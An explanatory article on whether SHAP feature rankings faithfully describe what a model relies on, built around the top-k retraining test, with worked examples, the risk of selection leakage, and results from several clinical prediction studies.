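# Checking whether SHAP feature attributions are faithful by retraining on the top-ranked features

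## SHAP values, feature rankings and what it means for them to be faithful

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, and scientists in fields from medicine to geoscience now use it to list the inputs that matter most to a model. Analysts often check such a list by training a new model on only the top-ranked inputs and comparing its accuracy with that of the original. How to interpret this comparison depends on what SHAP measures and what the list is supposed to describe.

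### Models, held-out data and scores

A model here is a function fitted to a table of past cases. Each row is a case, such as a patient. One column, the target, holds the outcome to predict, and the other columns are the features, such as age and blood pressure. Training adjusts the function until its outputs fit the targets. A flexible model can do this partly by memorising chance patterns in the training rows, so analysts set some rows aside before training and score the model on this held-out data.

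For a yes-or-no target, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. If 5 patients in 100 die, a model that always predicts survival is 95% accurate. A common alternative is the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. This curve plots the share of positives the model flags correctly against the share of negatives it flags wrongly, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

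Both scores compare predictions with outcomes, but neither shows which features produced the predictions. SHAP is meant to show that. In what follows, "the full model" is the model trained on all the features, and its SHAP values are the ones being checked.

### The Shapley value, with a calculation by hand

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind SHAP in 1953 as a way to split a game's joint payoff among its players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in profit when they arrive. This credit depends on the order, since someone whose skills duplicate a colleague's adds less if they arrive after that colleague. Shapley's rule therefore averages each employee's credit over all possible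 orders.

In SHAP the features take the place of the employees, and the model's output for one case takes the place of the profit. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the change in output when $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

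Suppose we want to explain the output of the model $f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab$ at $a = b = 1$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be 0 or 1 and an unknown feature counts as 0. The output is 10 with neither feature known, 14 with only $a$, 12 with only $b$, and 22 with both. If $a$ comes first, it gets 4 and $b$ gets the remaining 8. If $b$ comes first, it gets 2 and $a$ gets 10. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 7 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, which sum to 22 − 10 = 12. The $6ab$ term, which neither feature can produce alone, is split equally between them.

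Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets nothing.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, its share does not fall.

The proof takes $v$ as given, however. It guarantees a principled division of whatever $v$ describes, and $v$ still has to come from somewhere.

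### The value function: what counts as not knowing a feature

An ordinary model needs a number in every column, so it can't take $b$ as unknown. The value function is the rule for producing an output when some features are unknown. The all-zero baseline above is the simplest such rule, but zero is often arbitrary. In one of the survey's examples, a man's share for gender is 0 if the column codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes men as 1, though the two models make identical predictions.

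Most SHAP software instead fills the gaps with values from real data and averages the resulting outputs. The marginal value function draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In practice this means keeping the case's own values for the features in $S$, copying the rest from a randomly chosen row, running the model, and averaging over many rows. ("Marginal" here refers to the marginal distribution in statistics and has nothing to do with marginal contributions. Many papers say "interventional" instead.) The conditional value function, also called observational, draws the unknown features only from cases that agree with the known ones:

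$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The two rules agree when the features are independent. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and each equals 1 in half the rows. The average output is then 14.5, and at $a = b = 1$ both rules give shares of 4.25 and 3.25. These differ from 7 and 5 because the comparison is now with the average output instead of the output for a row of zeros.

Correlated features make the marginal and conditional rules disagree. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the model is $f = x_1$, but the data also contain a second feature, $x_2$, that tends to match $x_1$. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, they agree in 90% of rows, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The marginal rule gives $x_1$ the whole difference of 0.5 from the average output and $x_2$ nothing. Under the conditional rule, learning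 that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so $x_2$ gets 0.2 and $x_1$ only 0.3, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

The same happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Its test AUC was 0.772, meaning that if you pair a person who died with one who survived, the model gives the person who died a higher risk about 77% of the time. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, so BMI got no credit under the marginal rule. It got some under the conditional rule because it correlates with features the model does use.

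The marginal rule also has a drawback, because copying values from unrelated rows can pair a very high weight with a very low BMI, and the model's output for such an impossible person may mean little. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, defend the conditional rule as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it is much harder to compute, because few rows exactly match a given case on several features at once. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which amounts to using the marginal rule. The term "SHAP values" can therefore refer to quantities computed with either rule.

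Exact calculation from the formula also needs $v$ for every subset, more than a million of them for 20 features. Three algorithms that avoid this come up repeatedly:

- TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced, computes SHAP values for models built from decision trees, exactly under the marginal rule and approximately under the conditional one.
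- KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values for any model by running it with sampled subsets of features and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs, normally under the marginal rule.
- GradientSHAP approximates them for neural networks by averaging the slope of the output at random points between the case and reference cases, multiplied by how far the feature differs between the two.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

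A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one prediction. To describe a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values over $m$ cases. With $\phi_{ij}$ as the SHAP value of feature $j$ in case $i$, the score is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Sorting the features by this score gives the global SHAP ranking. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computed the scores on held-out data for three kinds of model and combined them into a consensus ranking. The paper studies fatty particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver.

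The toy model shows what the averaging does. With $a$ and $b$ independent and the four possible cases equally common, the SHAP values are:

| Case | Output | SHAP value of *a* | SHAP value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 22 | +4.25 | +3.25 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 14 | +2.75 | −3.25 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 12 | −4.25 | +1.75 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 10 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Mean absolute value | | 3.5 | 2.5 |

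The score uses absolute values because plain averages would be zero for both features. The ranking puts $a$ first, but $b$ has the larger effect in the second row, so the global order is wrong for a quarter of the cases.

Taking absolute values also removes the sign. If increasing a feature always moves the output in the same direction, only that direction is lost, and a plot can restore it, but some features have no overall direction. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a model that adds a multiple of $x_1^2$ to a multiple of $x_2$, where $x_1$ is spread symmetrically around zero. If the first multiple is large enough, $x_1$ ranks first, yet the best straight-line fit to its effect is flat because high and low values push the output the same way.

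Averaging also hides large effects on small groups. A feature that shifts the prediction by 10 points for one patient in a hundred and has no effect on the others scores 0.1, below a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.2. For this reason, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues examined the individual SHAP values, and found risk factors for death that were rare in the US population but had large effects where they occurred.

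Practitioners discard features with SHAP scores near zero, but even a score of exactly zero does not justify this, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in a plane, and the model's output varies with the first feature around the ring. The marginal SHAP value of that feature is nonetheless zero at every point. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that fall off the ring, and they chose the outputs there so that the contributions cancel. They found the example with a linear program, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces it. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, which takes little extra computation. They prove that a small average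 over the shuffled data does justify dropping the feature.

### Faithful to the model, true to the data, or plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. A global SHAP ranking is faithful in this sense if it correctly describes what the trained model relies on. Changing the high-ranked features should alter that model's outputs a lot, and changing the low-ranked ones should alter them little. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so there will always be inputs where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and prefer to assess it for a given model and task, or for a given region of the inputs.

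People also read rankings as showing which features carry information about the target, or which ones an expert would expect to see. Both can differ from which features the model relies on, as BMI in the mortality model shows. The model does not rely on BMI, because it has no access to it. BMI may still carry information about mortality in the data, particularly through its correlation with waist circumference, and a doctor would probably find a list of risk factors that includes BMI sensible.

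In a 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the difference between being faithful to the model and being faithful to the data in two settings. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values and tracked the predicted risk. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one, as expected if the marginal ranking identifies what the model uses. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

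So spreading credit to genes the lasso had dropped made one ranking a better guide to the data but a worse description of the lasso. Anyone who judged the two rankings by how many informative genes they found would have preferred the less faithful one. Some methods can only show which features matter in the data, not which ones the model relies on. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) acknowledges this limit in the method it describes, which estimates feature importance from the data and a model's predictions when the model itself can't be run.

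Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation leaves the judge worse off than an unconvincing one, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt. Human approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. They also argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

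The original SHAP paper appealed to human judgement. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide credit in simple scenarios, such as a sickness score of 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both together. The answers agreed with SHAP more than with two rival methods, and the paper took this as support. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among works that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. The experiment has some merit, since the participants knew the whole rule and could hardly be mistaken about how the score worked. But they were giving their views on how to share out credit, and agreement on that in a two-symptom puzzle is weak evidence about a model with hundreds of features.

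### Why there is usually no answer key

A SHAP ranking can't be checked against the true one, because no ground-truth attribution exists, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Part of the difficulty is complexity. Every split in an ensemble of a thousand trees can be inspected, but nobody can tell from the splits which features matter most. The difficulty remains even with a simple model. The toy model's formula is fully known, yet the share of $a$ at $a = b = 1$ was 7 against a baseline of zeros and 4.25 against the average case. Both numbers are correct, because the size of a feature's importance depends on the baseline chosen.

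Researchers can more easily determine whether a model uses a feature at all, and they can construct cases where they know the answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification in which researchers insert shortcut words into the training data, confirm that the trained model depends on them, and check whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. The protocol tests only the ranking of the inserted words, not the order of the other features.

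For ordinary models, faithfulness can only be tested by proxy, by checking something that a faithful explanation ought to predict. Retraining on the top-ranked features is one such test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Results can be mixed even within a single study. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the sizes of the effects, at 0.26 in the study's linear version and 0.28 in its neural-network version, but the study found no significant correlation for the direction of the effects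 in either version.

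## How the top-k retraining test is run

If the $k$ highest-ranked features are the ones that matter, a new model trained on those features alone should predict about as well as the full model. The top-k retraining test checks whether it does. The idea comes from research on image models, where it goes by the name keep-and-retrain. For a table of data, the test has seven steps:

1. Split the rows at random into a training set and a test set, keeping all rows from the same patient on the same side.
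2. Train the full model on the training rows, using all the features.
3. Compute the global SHAP ranking from the training rows only.
4. Choose $k$ without looking at any test results.
5. Delete the other columns and train the reduced model from scratch on the same training rows.
6. Score both models on the test rows with the same performance measure.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with other random splits and seeds, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

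The reduced model in step 5 is trained from scratch, so only the list of features carries over from the full model. The reduced model learns its own rule from the remaining columns, and that rule may differ greatly from the full model's.

The precaution in step 1 stops a model from scoring well by recognising patients from its training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as a sample of 30 if the model is meant for new patients.

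Step 7 is needed because many learning algorithms use random numbers, so training twice on the same rows gives slightly different models. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this across 2,047 tabular datasets. Changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, typically moved the AUC of a random forest (an average of many randomised decision trees) by about 0.003. A gap of that size between two models may be noise. The choice of split can matter more. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, one procedure's AUC ranged from 0.681 to 0.726 over five repetitions on the same 465 records. Both models should therefore use the same splits, so that an easy or difficult test set affects both. More splits show how much the result depends on the split, but they don't add patients.

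### The accuracy gap and the share retained

Let $M_{\text{full}}$ be the test score of the full model and $M_k$ that of the reduced model. The accuracy gap is

$$G_k=M_{\text{full}}-M_k$$

The gap is negative if the reduced model does better, which can happen when the deleted columns were mostly noise. For error measures, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed.

The same gap can be trivial for one model and serious for another. A loss of 0.01 is small for a model with an AUC of 0.87, but a model with an AUC of 0.52 was only 0.02 better than guessing, so it has lost half of what it learned. The share of above-chance performance retained takes this into account:

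$$R_k=\frac{M_k-M_{\text{chance}}}{M_{\text{full}}-M_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $M_{\text{chance}}$ is the score of a model that ignores the features.

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, provide a case to work through. They predicted which of 2,195 surgical patients in intensive care would develop an infection with *Acinetobacter baumannii* bacteria resistant to carbapenems, a class of last-resort antibiotics. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.866 with 19 features and 0.856 with five. The gap is 0.010, and the share retained is

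$$R_5=\frac{0.856-0.5}{0.866-0.5}=\frac{0.356}{0.366}\approx 97\%$$

Dividing 0.856 by 0.866 would give 99%, but this flatters the reduced model by giving it credit for the 0.5 that random guessing achieves.

The chance level is 0.5 for the AUC, the share of the most common outcome for accuracy, and the share of positive cases for the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). This curve shows how the proportion of flagged cases that are positive changes as the model flags more of the positive cases.

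The choice of performance measure can change the result. *Dense phenotyping from electronic health records enables machine learning-based prediction* (Abraham, Le and colleagues, 2022) used the billing codes in women's records before 28 weeks of pregnancy to predict preterm birth. The full model had an AUC of 0.72 and a PR-AUC of 0.34, and a simpler model using the top 15 codes had 0.70 and 0.30. Chance level is 0.5 for the AUC and 0.12 for the PR-AUC, so the simpler model retained 91% of the above-chance performance by AUC but only 82% by PR-AUC. Rounding also matters when scores are this close to chance. Both AUCs are rounded to two decimal places, so 0.72 could be anything from 0.715 to 0.725, and the 91% could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%.

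### Results from clinical studies

Gao and colleagues' main model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its AUC was 0.867 with all 19 features, 0.869 with the top ten and 0.867 with the top five. The top five features were days on mechanical ventilation, days with a central venous catheter (a tube in a large vein), length of stay in intensive care, carbapenem use, and whether the patient had a central venous catheter.

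Two of these five features describe the same catheter. A patient without one has zero catheter days, so the yes-or-no column adds almost no information beyond the number of days, and the model effectively has about four features. Gao and colleagues screened for overlapping features, but only for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.9, and no pair reached that threshold.

"All features" here means the 19 that had already passed Boruta, a filter that keeps features more useful to a random forest than randomly shuffled columns. The test therefore compares five features with 19 preselected ones, and it can't show what the filter discarded.

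Four other medical studies from 2026 give a sense of the range of results:

- Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity*, separated mild from severe pneumonia using blood counts.
- Ji, Hu and Li (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, studied patients with traumatic brain injury.
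- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter validation of an explainable machine-learning model for APL, AMoL, and ALL*, distinguished three types of acute leukaemia.
- Majyambere, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning*, predicted diabetes from reported symptoms.

| Study and model | Features | Full model | Reduced model | Gap | Share retained |
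|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, gradient boosting | 19 → 10 | AUC 0.867 | 0.869 | −0.002 | 101% |
| Gao and colleagues, gradient boosting | 19 → 5 | AUC 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Guan and colleagues, random forest | 24 → 9 | AUC 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Ji and colleagues, random forest | 17 → 11 | AUC 0.923 | 0.924 | −0.001 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, random forest | 24 → 18 | AUC 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.004 | 99% |
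| Wang and colleagues, random forest | 24 → 12 | AUC 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.107 | 76% |
| Majyambere and colleagues, neural network | 16 → 10 | Accuracy 95.2% | 93.3% | 1.9 points | 94% |

In the diabetes study's results, retraining on the ten SHAP features gave 93.27% accuracy, compared with 95.19% for all 16 features. These percentages correspond to a test set of 104 people, so the gap of 1.9 points means two fewer correct predictions. The study's conclusion reports 95.19% for the SHAP set, but in the results that figure belongs to a different set of ten, which the researchers ranked by the neural network's weights.

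### Choosing k

A test at a single $k$ checks which features are in the top $k$, but not their order. Reversing the top five would leave the same five columns and so the same reduced model. Training a reduced model at each of many values of $k$ checks more of the ranking, because each cut-off divides the list at a different place.

A curve also shows whether the chosen $k$ is close to a sharp drop. Wang and colleagues removed features one at a time, from 24 down to one. Removing the six lowest-ranked features lowered AUC by 0.004 in total, but removing the next one lowered it by a further 0.029. A single test at $k=18$ would have looked reassuring despite the drop at $k=17$.

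Practical needs sometimes fix $k$ in advance. Majyambere and colleagues used ten features because health professionals at a workshop in Rwanda had asked for a form that community health workers could fill in quickly. Fixing $k$ this way prevents researchers from choosing the cut-off that gives the best result, though the number may have little to do with how the model works.

Another approach is to cut the list where the importance scores level off. Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, kept 100 of about 1,092 features, which together accounted for 76% of the total SHAP importance. This rule needs no accuracy scores, but it can't show that the features accounting for the other 24% were dispensable. The study gives no score for models trained on all the features, so readers can't calculate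 how the cut changed accuracy.

A third option is to set k where accuracy starts to fall. The accuracy scores then have to come from cross-validation on the training set, which involves dividing the training rows into parts called folds, training on all but one, scoring on the one left out, and repeating until each fold has been left out once. Ji and colleagues removed three features at a time and scored each remaining set this way. The cross-validated AUC was 0.954 with 17 features, 0.956 with 14, 0.954 with 11 and 0.941 with eight. They had decided to stop if the AUC fell by more than 2% or if the fall was statistically significant. The fall from 11 features to eight was only 1.4%, but it was significant, so they kept 11. Guan and colleagues likewise kept the smallest set whose AUC was not significantly below the full model's, a rule that depends on the number of patients as well as on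 the features.

Choosing $k$ by test score would undermine the test, because the highest of several scores is usually high partly by luck. Roth measured a similar effect by picking the best of ten model configurations by test score, which raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Reduced models with neighbouring values of $k$ are more alike than those ten configurations, so the inflation would probably be smaller here, but it could still matter because many of the gaps in the table are below 0.005.

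### Keeping everything except the features the same

The comparison is cleanest when only the features change. In the preterm-birth study, Abraham and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm. They took the top 15 codes from a model made of boosted decision trees and trained a logistic regression on them, which adds up weighted features and doesn't automatically model interactions between them. The fall in AUC from 0.72 to 0.70 could come from the missing codes, the simpler algorithm or both. Training boosted trees on the same 15 codes would separate the two effects.

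A SHAP ranking also describes only one model. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), on predicting the diameter of spun fibres, points out that models with similar accuracy can rank features differently. In the worked example above, Gao and colleagues took the top five features from the gradient-boosting model and retrained all eight learners on them. The random forest's 97% therefore shows how well a random forest does with the gradient-boosting model's top features, and doesn't test the forest's own SHAP ranking.

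The diabetes study has the same complication. Its SHAP ranking came from the neural network, but the biggest improvement was in a nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar past cases. That model's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.2% with ten features. Nearest neighbours uses every column to judge similarity, so it probably gained from having fewer irrelevant ones, which is little evidence of what the neural network relied on.

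Analysts also have to decide whether to retune the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number and depth of the trees. Keeping them the same means that only the features change, but settings that suit 19 columns may not suit five. For example, a random forest that considers four random columns at each split chooses from about a fifth of the columns when there are 19 but from most of them when there are five, so its trees become more alike. Retuning shows how well the reduced model can perform with its features, but the comparison is fair only if the full model is tuned as thoroughly. Gao and colleagues reran their whole pipeline for each set of features.

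The last choice is whether to delete the unwanted columns or fill them with a constant, such as the training average. A constant column carries no information, so both options usually give nearly the same result after retraining. Filling is convenient for neural networks that need a fixed number of inputs. The columns have to be filled during both training and testing. Filling them only when scoring the already trained full model is a different procedure, the frozen-model test.

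### Selection leakage

The most serious mistake is to let the test outcomes influence the ranking. With enough features, some will match the outcomes by chance, including in the test rows. If the analyst ranks features with a model trained on every row, these features can reach the top. The reduced model then scores well on the test rows because the analyst picked its features partly for their fit to those rows. This is called selection leakage, and it occurs even if the reduced model is trained only on the training rows.

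Selecting features on all the data before cross-validation can inflate accuracy. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example of 60 cases whose labels are random, so no model should predict them better than chance. Selecting features this way gives an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% when they are selected within the training folds.

In a top-k retraining test, leakage in the ranking makes the ranking look better than it is. The full model uses every column regardless of order, so the leakage raises only the reduced model's score, which narrows the gap between the two scores.

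The effect can be larger than the differences researchers want to measure. In the prostate-cancer study, selecting features on all the data raised the AUC by about 0.041. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, which predicts progression to Alzheimer's disease, the same mistake raised an AUC from 0.737 to 0.773. Leakage inflates weak predictions most. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* used brain scans to predict attention problems, and leakage raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.01 to 0.48. For age, which the scans predicted well, it added only 0.03.

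These studies had many features and comparatively few people. Roth found that leakage from feature selection was negligible in ordinary tabular data. It averaged 0.018 of AUC in the 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. The study by Gao and colleagues had 19 features and over 2,000 patients, so even a badly placed ranking step would probably have made little difference. The placement could matter much more in the study by Shetty and colleagues, which had about 1,092 features and 896 training cases.

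### Where to put the ranking step

Whether a score can be trusted depends on which rows were used to rank the features. The table compares four arrangements. A "sealed" test set means one that is not used for ranking, tuning or choosing $k$.

| Where the ranking takes place | Cross-validated score of the reduced model | Score on a sealed test set |
|---|---|---|
| On all rows, before any split | Too optimistic | No sealed set remains |
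| Once on the training set, before cross-validation | Too optimistic | Safe |
| In each training fold, then averaged into one list | Too optimistic | Safe |
| In each training fold, with a separate list for each | Safe, if $k$ is fixed beforehand | Safe |

The standard advice is to rank features separately in each fold. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recommends treating feature selection as part of training and redoing it in every fold. *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation* does this, re-ranking blood proteins within the training part of each split. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) points out that each fold may then select different features. The average score therefore evaluates the whole procedure of training, ranking and cutting, rather than any single ranked list. A sealed test set is a more direct way to check one particular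 model's ranking.

Shetty and colleagues ranked the features once, on the whole training set, and reused that ranking in every cross-validation fold. Because the ranking had already used each fold's held-out rows, leakage may have affected the cross-validated scores. The separate test set was not used in the ranking, so it avoids this leakage. Their random forest was 85.8% accurate on that set, close to the 86.6% in cross-validation.

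Ji and colleagues also selected features on the whole training set before cross-validating, which may partly explain why their AUC fell from 0.954 in cross-validation to 0.923 on the test set. But they didn't use the test set to make any decisions, so their test-set comparison of the full model (0.923) with the reduced one (0.924) is sound.

Averaging the lists causes a subtler problem. Wang and colleagues computed SHAP values separately in each of five training folds, which is safe, but they then averaged the results into one ranking and scored it on the same five folds. Every patient had been in the training data for four of the five rankings, so the averaged ranking drew on the same patients it was scored on. With 7,077 patients and 24 features, the bias is probably small. Wang and colleagues also held out data from three other hospitals, where the 18-feature model had AUCs of 0.89, 0.87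 and 0.90. These are sound estimates for that model, but the study gives no matching scores for the 24-feature model, so the difference in AUC between the two can't be calculated for these hospitals.

Some researchers train the model on the training rows but compute the SHAP values on the test rows. Abraham and colleagues did this before scoring their 15-code model on the same rows, and *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* also ranks features on its test set. This is a milder fault because SHAP values depend on the model and the feature values but not on the test outcomes, so the ranking can't favour features that happen to match those outcomes. The ranking can still adapt to the mix of cases in the test set. Computing the SHAP values on the training rows avoids this and has no drawback.

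### Building a smaller model or validating an explanation

Retraining on the top-ranked features can test SHAP's ranking or produce a smaller model. Gao and colleagues wanted a model that would be easier to use in a hospital, so the reduced model's score on new patients matters most. If five measurements predict as well as 19, the hospital saves work whether or not SHAP ranked them correctly. Changing the learning algorithm is also reasonable for this purpose, because the small model doesn't have to describe the large one.

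Validating an explanation is more demanding, because the result has to depend on whether the ranking is right. The learner should stay the same, and the reduced model should be compared with models trained on control subsets, such as randomly picked features. A good score from the top five features is weak support for the ranking if five random features do equally well.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) tested a SHAP feature ranking for a knowledge-tracing model, which uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether they will answer the next question correctly. The study removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model, and compared the drop in AUC with the drop from removing the same number of random features. Removing the top-ranked features lowered AUC more for every number of features tested, with all three seeds and on both datasets.

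## What near-equal accuracy shows and what it leaves open

If the accuracy gap is close to zero, the ranking passes the top-k retraining test. A pass directly supports only the conclusion that the top $k$ features are enough for this learning algorithm to reach about the same score on this data as with all the features. Another algorithm might need more features, for instance if it can't model interactions. The same $k$ features might also not be enough at another hospital where the features relate to each other differently.

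The conclusion also applies only to accuracy, and two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions. If each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and they never err on the same case, they disagree on 20% of cases.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on the mutual information between the remaining inputs and the target, which measures how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the target. A pass therefore indicates that the top $k$ columns hold nearly all the information about the target that the full model used. The test takes only a ranked list and a score from the full model, so a different full model with the same list and score would give the same result.

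In Gao and colleagues' study of *Acinetobacter* infections, retraining showed that the five top-ranked features were enough for gradient boosting to reach an AUC of 0.867 in those patients. It didn't show that these are the only five that would be enough, because it tested just one of the 11,628 possible sets of five from the 19 features.

### Six conclusions that do not follow

People often read more into a pass than sufficiency. None of these conclusions follows from one:

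- The full model used the top $k$ features. The reduced model learns from whatever information its columns hold, and the full model may have taken the same information from other columns.
- The full model ignored the remaining features. Suppose its output is 0.6 times one column plus 0.4 times an exact copy of that column. Retraining on the first column alone costs no accuracy, yet changing only the copy would alter the full model's output.
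- The order and sizes of the scores are right. A test at one $k$ doesn't check the order within the top $k$, and even a test at many values of $k$ never checks the sizes, because scores of 5, 4 and 3 produce the same list as scores of 100, 2 and 1.
- The signs are right. If you reverse the sign of every SHAP value, each risk factor looks protective, but the mean absolute values stay the same and so does the test result.
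- The explanations of single predictions are right. If you give every patient's SHAP values to a different patient, the averages don't change, so the ranking still passes. *Zorro* (2021) calls the removal version of the test global for a related reason: it removes one fixed set of features for all cases.
- Any of the features is a cause. Length of stay in intensive care could predict infection because a longer stay means more exposure to bacteria, or because sicker patients both stay longer and catch more infections. The reduced model would be equally accurate either way. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

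The reversed signs and the shuffled patients are extreme cases, but they show that the test cannot detect these two kinds of error. Its ability to detect errors about which features the full model used depends on how redundant the features are.

### A wrong ranking that passes

Suppose the target is +1 or −1 equally often. A feature $x_1$ is also +1 or −1, and it matches the target in 90% of cases, both when $x_1=1$ and when $x_1=-1$. A second feature, $x_2$, is an exact copy of $x_1$, such as the same laboratory result stored under another name. The full model uses only $x_1$. It predicts a probability of 0.9 that the target is +1 when $x_1=1$ and 0.1 when $x_1=-1$, so its accuracy is 90%.

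A ranking that puts $x_2$ first is wrong about this model, because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. Yet if $k=1$ and we retrain on $x_2$ alone, the reduced model learns the same rule from the copy and is also 90% accurate. Neither more data nor another performance measure would reveal the mistake, because the two models make identical predictions on every row where the columns agree.

The mistake matters when the columns no longer match. If a software fault filled $x_1$ with random values, the full model's accuracy would fall to 50%, but the same fault in $x_2$ would not lower it. Someone who trusted the ranking would protect $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

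Whether SHAP itself would make this mistake depends on the value function. The table shows the output for a case with $x_1=x_2=1$ when different features are known, followed by the resulting Shapley values. The last column uses a new, ideally trained model for each subset of features.

| | Marginal rule | Conditional rule | New model for each subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
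| Only $x_1$ known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the marginal rule, learning $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. Under the conditional rule, learning either feature reveals the other. Whichever is learned first gets the full 0.4 and the other gets nothing, so each gets half when we average over the two orders.

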